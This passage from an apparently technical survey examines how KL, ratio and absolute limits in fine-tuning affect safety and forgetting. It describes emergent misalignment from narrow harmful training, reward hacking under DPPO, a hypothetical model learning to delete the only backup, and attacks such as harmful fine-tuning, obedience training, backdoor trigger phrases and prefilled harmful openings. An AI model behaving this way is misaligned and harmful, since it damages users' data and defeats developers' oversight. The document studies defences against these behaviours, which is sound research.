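PPO and DPPO either use a token's contribution in full or drop it entirely, so a tiny change in p near the limit can switch the contribution off. Once a token is outside the limit, nothing pulls it back. Yao and colleagues replaced DPPO's cutoff with a smooth penalty and called the result divergence regularized policy optimization (DRPO). For each token, it maximises

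(p/q) · A − (|A|/2δ) · q · (p/q − 1)²

When an update moves p away from q, the token's ordinary contribution is multiplied by 1 − |p − q|/δ. With δ = 0.2, the contribution is halved when p and q differ by 0.1, vanishes when they differ by 0.2 and reverses beyond that. When an update moves p back towards q, the factor is 1 + |p − q|/δ.

The factor |A| keeps the limit the same for every token. Without it, the penalty would balance the reward at a change of δ|A|, so tokens with a large advantage could change more. Removing the factor made training less stable and less accurate.

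The factor q makes the limit absolute. An older method, simple policy optimization, leaves it out, so its penalty is a weighted chi-squared divergence and its correction can grow without limit for rare tokens. In a sample from a 30-billion-parameter model, 7.8% of tokens had a probability of 0.01 or less.

It might seem simpler to add an ordinary KL or total variation penalty, but their gradients do not produce an absolute limit. With the usual estimate of KL from one sample, p/q − 1 − log(p/q), the penalty cancels the reward at a ratio of

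1/(1 − 2δ) for good responses and 1/(1 + 2δ) for bad ones

With δ = 0.1, the ratio limits are 1.25 and 0.83 for every token, similar to PPO's clipping range. The sampled total variation penalty, |p/q − 1|, has a different defect. Its correction is equally strong however far the token's probability has moved, so it sets no limit at any particular distance.

A KL threshold and a KL penalty therefore treat rare tokens differently. The total KL divergence stays small until a lot of probability has moved, so DPPO's threshold allows enormous ratios for rare tokens. The effect of a penalty depends on how much it grows with the next small increase in a token's probability. That growth is proportional to 1 − q/p, so it depends only on the ratio.

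In six settings with models of 1.5 to 35 billion parameters, DRPO matched or beat ratio clipping, simple policy optimization and DPPO. It also beat a plain KL penalty in all six settings, and several KL and total variation penalties in more limited tests.

The experiments set δ to 12.5, which casts some doubt on this explanation because a probability can't change by more than 1. If the software implements the formula, the factor stays between 0.92 and 1.08 and never reverses an update. Either the experiments measure δ on another scale, or the pull back towards the limit can't explain the results.

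The same group found that DPPO worked best with a threshold of 0.15 at ordinary precision but 0.6 when training and generation both used 8-bit numbers. Qi and colleagues had reported that thresholds between 0.10 and 0.20 gave similar results. A suitable absolute limit therefore seems to depend on how much numerical noise separates the two policies.

A smooth penalty can help even when it is based on the ratio rather than an absolute measure. *Ratio-Variance Regularized Policy Optimization for Efficient LLM Fine-tuning* penalises the variance of the ratio instead of imposing a hard cutoff. It reports average gains of up to 17% over clipping methods, with about half as many sampled responses. Some of the harm that researchers attribute to ratios may therefore come from discarding tokens at a fixed cutoff.

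### When the rare token is harmful

Learning faster from rare tokens is useful when they begin a correct proof, but an absolute limit also allows it when they begin a harmful command. Suppose the token that starts a command to delete the only backup has a rollout probability of 0.000001, and the model almost always completes the command after that token. An absolute limit of 0.2 lets the probability of deletion rise to about 0.2 in one update. Under a strict ratio limit of 1.2, the same rise would take 67 updates.

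Defenders of the absolute limit can reply that it was meant to keep updates reliable, not to guarantee safety. The policy improvement bound concerns the reward that training measures, so if that reward favours deleting the backup, a reliable update makes deletion more likely. When Qi and colleagues write of distinguishing "safe and unsafe updates", they mean by "safe" that an update keeps training stable. Ratio clipping offers no lasting protection either, because the rollout policy keeps changing and many of these training runs last several hundred steps.

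The reply is correct about the limit's purpose, but a delay can still be useful. Under the strict ratio limit, the probability of deletion would take about 30 updates to rise from 0.001 to 0.2, so developers who test the model regularly might notice the problem in time. An absolute limit would not give them that time. However, the model has to sample the harmful token before training can reward it directly. With 4,096 responses per batch and one opportunity per response, a one-in-a-million token would appear about once every 244 batches.

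Developers can also restrict the total change, separately from the change in each update. BandPO limits each update and includes a KL penalty towards a frozen reference in its objective, but DPPO's objective has no such penalty.

The closest evidence on this risk is an experiment in which Qi and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter chat model on a learned reward. After 150 steps, DPPO had reached a reward of 51.3 and GRPO 36.7. DPPO also scored higher on AlpacaEval, a separate test of answer quality, by 80.9% to 77.1%. By step 450 the rewards had risen to 70.3 and 45.2, but later checkpoints scored lower on AlpacaEval, which the researchers attributed to reward hacking. A method that raises a proxy reward faster may also over-optimise it sooner.

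## What constrained fine-tuning preserves and what it costs

Companies that offer language models often let customers fine-tune the models on their own examples. The provider wants the model to learn the customer's task without losing its safety training, so the obvious reference is the aligned model from before fine-tuning. Most of this training teaches the model to imitate example answers instead of maximising a reward, but developers can still add a penalty to the training loss for deviating from the reference.

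### Defences against emergent misalignment

A model that learns one narrow bad habit can start behaving badly in general, an effect known as emergent misalignment. One model trained to write code with hidden security flaws suggested self-harm in reply to an everyday question. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) compares defences that a provider can apply during training.

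Two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, were fine-tuned on insecure code or on subtly harmful legal, medical or security advice, using 5,400 examples each time. GPT-4o-mini then graded the models' answers to 24 open-ended questions on other subjects and to new questions from the training domain.

The KL penalty in these experiments adds to the loss 0.1 times the divergence from the original model, measured on the customer's examples. A second penalty, LDIFS, adds the squared distance between the two models' features, the numbers that a network computes on the way to its output. A third defence leaves the loss unchanged and mixes in 5% of extra data, made up of harmless questions with good answers. The researchers either drew these examples at random or selected non-refusals to which deliberately misaligned models gave much lower probability than the aligned model did.

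They also trained on two harmless tasks, to see whether the defences interfered with learning them. One was arithmetic with swapped symbols, where + might mean "multiply". The other was answering questions about texts in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The table gives percentages for the smaller model. The first three columns average over the four harmful datasets, and the arithmetic column averages over three ways of swapping the symbols.

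| Defence | Broad misalignment | Incoherent answers | Bad answers in the trained domain | Swapped arithmetic | Faroese questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 18.1 | 35.7 | 34.0 | 41.6 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 1.3 | 19.2 | 0.3 | 44.6 |
| Feature penalty | 18.8 | 17.8 | 36.0 | 34.0 | 39.5 |
| Random safe data | 2.2 | 18.5 | 35.5 | 33.9 | 40.9 |
| Selected safe data | 1.0 | 13.4 | 36.3 | 35.7 | 40.3 |

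Here, a defence is better if the model still gives bad answers in the trained domain, because those answers mean that the model learned from its training data. The KL penalty removed more than 90% of the broad misalignment but also nearly half of this narrow learning. Selected safe data removed slightly more of the misalignment and none of the narrow learning.

Adjusting the KL penalty coefficient helped with only some of the data. With insecure code, a coefficient of 0.01 cut broad misalignment from 4.0% to 1.1% without reducing what the model learned. With legal advice, no coefficient removed broad misalignment while preserving what the model learned. A coefficient of 0.03 left broad misalignment at 18%, while 0.3 removed nearly all of it and nearly all of the learning. The penalty depends only on how much the outputs change, whether or not the provider wants the change.

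The ranking also differed for the larger model, where the KL penalty reduced average broad misalignment from 30.3% to 2.8% and selected safe data reduced it to 4.5%. Increasing the safe data from 5% to 50% lowered the figure to 0.3% but lengthened training. Most of these results come from single runs, so small differences mean little.

In another variant, the original model wrote the answers to the safe questions. Training on a model's own samples minimises the reversed KL divergence, which is averaged over the reference model's outputs. Mixing in such data therefore also limits deviation from the original model, but on ordinary questions instead of the customer's. With the 32-billion-parameter model, this data reduced incoherent answers to 1.8%, compared with 7.4% for safe data from elsewhere.

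### Harmless tasks that a KL penalty blocks

With the KL penalty, the model learned almost nothing about swapped arithmetic. A short calculation suggests why. Take a token that is always correct in the new task but has probability q under the original model. Training then minimises

−log p + 0.1 · KL(p, q)

where p is the token's new probability. The best p is 0.685 if q is one in a million, and 0.369 if q is one in a trillion. If an answer needs five such tokens, the model gets all five right only 15% or 0.7% of the time. A penalty that is mild at each token can therefore nearly block a task whose answers are very improbable under the reference.

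The penalty did no harm on Faroese, which looks like the harder case because the original model scored zero on it. The answers are phrases copied from the text, so the original model probably already gave their words a reasonable probability. How unfamiliar a task looks to a person therefore doesn't reliably predict what a relative limit will block.

Kaczér and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter model on school mathematics. Without a KL penalty, accuracy rose from 66% to 91%. With KL coefficients of 0.1, 0.3 and 1, it ended at 88%, 78% and 61%, so the strongest penalty left the model slightly less accurate than before training. Mixing in safe data did not reduce accuracy.

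No defence worked well in every experiment. One method adds an "evil" direction to the model's features during training, so that training is less likely to build it into the weights. This was the most effective defence against broad misalignment in the 7-billion-parameter model, with a misalignment rate of 0.8%, but at the same strength it cut accuracy to 38% in the mathematics experiment.

### When the penalty is removed

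A KL penalty may prevent emergent misalignment only while it is applied. Kaczér and colleagues report that Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) found that the penalty suppresses emergent misalignment, but that a little further training without it makes the misalignment general. The same study also found that broad misalignment is more stable than misalignment in a single domain and requires a smaller change in the weights. That would explain the relapse, since training without the penalty can move to the broader solution, which is easier to reach.

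A provider who relies on the penalty therefore has to apply it in every later round of fine-tuning. If someone else can train the model, for example because the weights are public, the penalty offers little lasting protection.

Gentler training does not seem to be a substitute for a constraint. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment mostly grows as the loss on the narrow data falls. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. None produced clearly better general behaviour at the same or a lower loss.

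*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples at first seemed to undo misalignment almost at once, but that this was largely an effect of differences in response length. With the lengths evened out, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. A test of whether a defence lasts should therefore control for the format of the training data as well as its content.

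### A tighter limit on the first few tokens

The penalties so far treat every token alike, but Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mainly changes how a response begins. Llama-2-7B-Chat, an aligned model, began 96% of its replies to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

Much of the aligned model's safety depends on the opening words of its reply. The version without safety training gave harmful answers to 69% of the requests, but to only 2% when the researchers began its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot". Conversely, when they began the aligned model's reply with five tokens of a harmful answer, it went on to give a harmful answer 42% of the time.

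Fine-tuning can quickly undo this thin layer. Training the aligned model on 100 harmful examples raised its share of harmful answers from 1.5% to 88% in six updates. The model's predictions changed most for the first few tokens of an answer.

They therefore designed a training objective with a separate limit for each position in the response. It multiplies a token's ordinary update by

2 / (1 + (p/q)^β)

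where q is the token's probability under the aligned model, p is its current probability and β sets the strength of the limit. The factor is 1 at the start, when p equals q, and shrinks as training raises p. This is a soft relative limit, because it depends only on the ratio.

In the experiments, β was 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. With β = 2, the update shrinks to a fifth of its normal size once the token has become three times as likely. For the same reduction, the token must become 81 times as likely with β = 0.5 and about 3.5 billion times as likely with β = 0.1, so tokens after the fifth are practically unconstrained.

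The table compares this design with one that uses the same β at every position. The first three columns of figures show how often the model gave harmful answers after three kinds of attack: training on harmful examples, training it to be "absolutely obedient", and planting a secret trigger phrase that switches off refusals. The last two show how well it learned from harmless data, measured by a score for summaries and accuracy in mathematics. All figures are percentages.

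| Limit | Harmful examples | Obedience | Trigger phrase | Summaries | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 1.5 | 0 | 1.7 | 25.5 | 25.5 |
| None | 88.9 | 79.5 | 90.9 | 51.7 | 41.7 |
| β = 0.1 everywhere | 86.2 | 41.6 | 74.4 | 51.7 | 39.4 |
| β = 0.5 everywhere | 7.2 | 17.1 | 24.3 | 49.8 | 34.8 |
| β = 2 everywhere | 0.5 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 42.5 | 2.1 |
| Tighter on the first five tokens | 4.6 | 8.1 | 10.9 | 50.1 | 37.4 |

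Concentrating the limit on the first five tokens gave better safety and better results on harmless tasks than applying β = 0.5 to every token. The strict uniform limit was the safest, but it left the model far worse at mathematics than before training. Tightening the limit on the opening tokens still lowered Llama's mathematics score by about four points, while a second model, Gemma, showed no loss.

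Part of the benefit comes from a warm-up in the constrained runs, which raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten updates. On harmless data, the warm-up accounted for nearly all of the benefit: after training on summaries, the rate of harmful answers was 3.8% with the warm-up alone, 3.2% with both the warm-up and the limit, and 23% with neither. In training on harmful examples, the warm-up alone gave no protection, and with the limit alone the rate still reached 29%. The limit has no effect while p equals q, so large early updates can do damage before it starts to work.

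This limit works only if the provider runs the training, and it protects only what the opening tokens control. To extend safety beyond those tokens, Qi, Panda and colleagues later trained a model to return to a refusal after a harmful beginning. Attacks that began its reply with five harmful tokens then succeeded 2.8% of the time, down from 42%. But unconstrained training on harmful examples still raised the rate of harmful answers to 55%, and combining the deeper training with the token limit brought no consistent further gain.

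*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages suppresses unsafe tokens throughout the response. Between positions 20 and 100, the average suppression was 2.7 times as strong as with ordinary preference training. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally introduce the assistant's turn into the middle of a harmful response and found a clear internal signal there that the content was harmful. The signal became clearer as the response went on. Models may therefore retain usable information about harm even at positions where safety training hardly changed the output.

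If safety training also changes later tokens, a strict limit on the first five doesn't cover all of its effects. Extending that limit would reintroduce the drawback shown in the table's fifth row, so the best positions for the strict limit depend on how the developers originally aligned the model.

### KL divergence and forgetting

Fine-tuning can erase many things besides safety. Researchers call the loss of earlier abilities catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) propose a law that a model forgets more the further it moves from the original in KL divergence, measured on the new task.

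Researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and a robot model on picking up a can. For each task they trained many versions, some by imitating example answers and some by reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. They then tested older abilities, such as general knowledge and coding. Among versions that had learned the new task equally well, those trained by reinforcement learning kept much more of their older abilities.

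KL divergence accounted for most of the difference between the methods. A curve based on it explained 71% of the variation in forgetting in the language model experiments, and 96% in a small network that learned to tell odd from even digits and was then tested on pictures of clothing.

The best predictor of forgetting was the reversed divergence, averaged over the original model's outputs. This direction penalises the loss of old behaviour but does little to keep rare actions rare, so it may not be a good safeguard against new disasters.

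Reinforcement learning stays close to the original model even without an explicit constraint, because it learns from the model's own samples and so mostly reinforces answers the model already gives. If every answer is either right or wrong, the nearest policy that is always right drops the wrong answers and keeps the right ones in their original proportions. For a model that was right 20% of the time, this policy has a KL divergence of only 1.6 nats from the original. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning reaches this policy under idealised conditions, which neural networks do not generally meet.

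In the digit task, it was also possible to calculate which training labels give perfect accuracy with the least KL divergence. Training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This result is the best evidence for the law because the divergence was changed deliberately, not just observed.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but the link between KL and forgetting did not always hold in their experiments. They trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on instructions, general knowledge and arithmetic, and included two safety tests when measuring what the models retained. Removing an explicit KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.05 made little difference, except for Llama models learning to follow instructions.

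There was little forgetting because the training data came from the current model. Imitation also caused little or no forgetting when the model wrote fresh examples at the start of each pass through the data and the researchers kept the correct ones. An explicit KL penalty may therefore add little to training that already samples from the model, at least for preserving common abilities.

*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal, 2026) found a less reliable relationship between KL and forgetting in models taught new facts from documents. Across the eight combinations of two models, two sets of documents and two older abilities, the correlation ranged from −0.55 to 0.54 and was negative in three. Each correlation covers only a handful of training methods, so these figures are too noisy to refute the law, but they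 are evidence against using KL on the new data as a general measure of safety.

There is also a theoretical reason for doubt. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that

change in average reward on the old task ≤ B · √(T · KL / 2)

where B is the range of the reward, T is the number of tokens and KL is the average divergence per token on the old task. With B = 1, 1,000 tokens and 0.0001 nats per token, average reward can change by at most 0.22. The guarantee does not hold for a divergence measured on the new task, unless the new prompts are close enough to the old ones.

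For example, a customer's examples may all be about writing invoices. A model could match the original perfectly on those examples and still delete the only backup when someone asks it to free disk space. In the misalignment experiments, a KL penalty measured on narrow data also protected behaviour on unrelated questions, so staying close to the original on narrow data often limits changes elsewhere. But developers who care about a particular behaviour should measure the limit on data that includes prompts testing it.

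### Distances in weights and features

A developer could instead limit how far the model's weights move, which requires no prompts. But weight changes of the same size can alter behaviour a little or a lot.

Suppose the logarithm of an action's odds is a weight multiplied by some feature of the situation. Raising the weight by 0.01 multiplies the odds by 1.01 if the feature is 1, and by 22,000 if the feature is 1,000. If the feature is always zero, the change has no effect. A limit on how far weights may change is therefore neither a relative nor an absolute limit on probabilities, because the changes in probability it permits depend on the rest of the network.

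Some methods try to correct for this by giving more importance to weights that affect the output more. The usual correction, based on Fisher information, approximates KL divergence for small changes, but it can be badly wrong for rare actions. If the action above has a probability of one in a million and the feature is 1,000, the approximation gives 0.00005 nats for the change of 0.01, while the true divergence is 0.19 nats, nearly 4,000 times as much.

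Shenfeld and colleagues compared such measures in the digit task. The table shows how much of the variation in forgetting each one explained.

| Measure of change | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| KL, averaged over the original model's outputs | 96% |
| KL, averaged over the new model's outputs | 93% |
| Total variation distance | 80% |
| Weights, with Fisher correction | 58% |
| Features, squared distance | 55% |
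| Weights, sum of absolute changes | 34% |

The size of the change in a model's weights was a poor predictor of forgetting, since large changes sometimes caused none and small ones sometimes caused a lot. Feature distance was little better as a predictor, because models trained by different methods forgot different amounts at the same distance.

The feature penalty in the misalignment experiments also failed, but that result is harder to interpret. Kaczér and colleagues tried coefficients from 0.01 to 1 and saw almost no effect on anything, including what the model learned. The penalty may have been too weak even at 1, and a much larger coefficient might have worked.

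Restricting which weight changes are possible can work better than measuring their size. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on that can change them only in a limited number of directions. Padmanabhan and colleagues compared LoRA with a KL penalty when teaching four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters from 5,000 invented news reports. The table gives average scores in percent.

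| Training | New facts | Following instructions | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 19.6 | 81.0 | 46.9 | 76.0 |
| No limit | 39.0 | 68.5 | 33.7 | 65.4 |
| KL penalty, 0.1 | 35.5 | 70.6 | 37.5 | 71.3 |
| LoRA | 35.4 | 78.3 | 45.1 | 75.3 |

With LoRA, the models learned about as many new facts as with the KL penalty and kept much more of their other skills. One likely reason is that the penalty measured divergence on news reports, which have little to do with mathematics or instructions.

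LoRA's advantage may also be smaller than it looks, because all methods used the learning rate that taught each model the most facts. With a lower learning rate and no limit, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model learned and kept about as much as it did with LoRA.

The skills that suffered most were those the models had gained after their initial training on text. Safety training also happens at that later stage, so it may be similarly fragile. But LoRA does not protect it from harmful data. Kaczér and colleagues used LoRA in all their main experiments and still saw broad misalignment. If, as Soligo and colleagues' finding suggests, broad misalignment takes a smaller change in the weights than narrow misalignment, a limit on that change would favour the worse outcome.

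### Relative and absolute limits on the same safety task

None of these studies compares a relative limit with an absolute one at matched strength on a safety task. The digit experiment comes closest. In it, KL predicted forgetting better than total variation distance did, but the two were compared as measurements of finished models, not as limits applied during training. A measure that predicts well when nobody is optimising against it may still make a poor limit, because an optimiser can exploit whatever the limit fails to restrict.

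The DPPO and DRPO experiments compare actual limits, but they measure progress in mathematics and use the rollout policy as the reference. The safety experiments compare relative limits with each other or with quite different defences.

A direct test would fine-tune one aligned model on the same data under each kind of limit, adjust the limits until both versions had learned the new skill equally well, and then compare their harmful behaviour. According to the theory, the difference should be largest for actions that the aligned model almost never takes, and current safety tests are too coarse to detect it. The lowest nonzero rate of broad misalignment that Kaczér and colleagues report is 0.04%, or one answer in 2,500. If a limit let the probability of a harmful action rise from one in a million to one in 100,000, testers would need about 300,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at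 least once.

Researchers could avoid most of that sampling by choosing specific harmful responses and calculating their probabilities directly, token by token. This would show how each limit affects rare actions, but only the ones the researchers thought to list.
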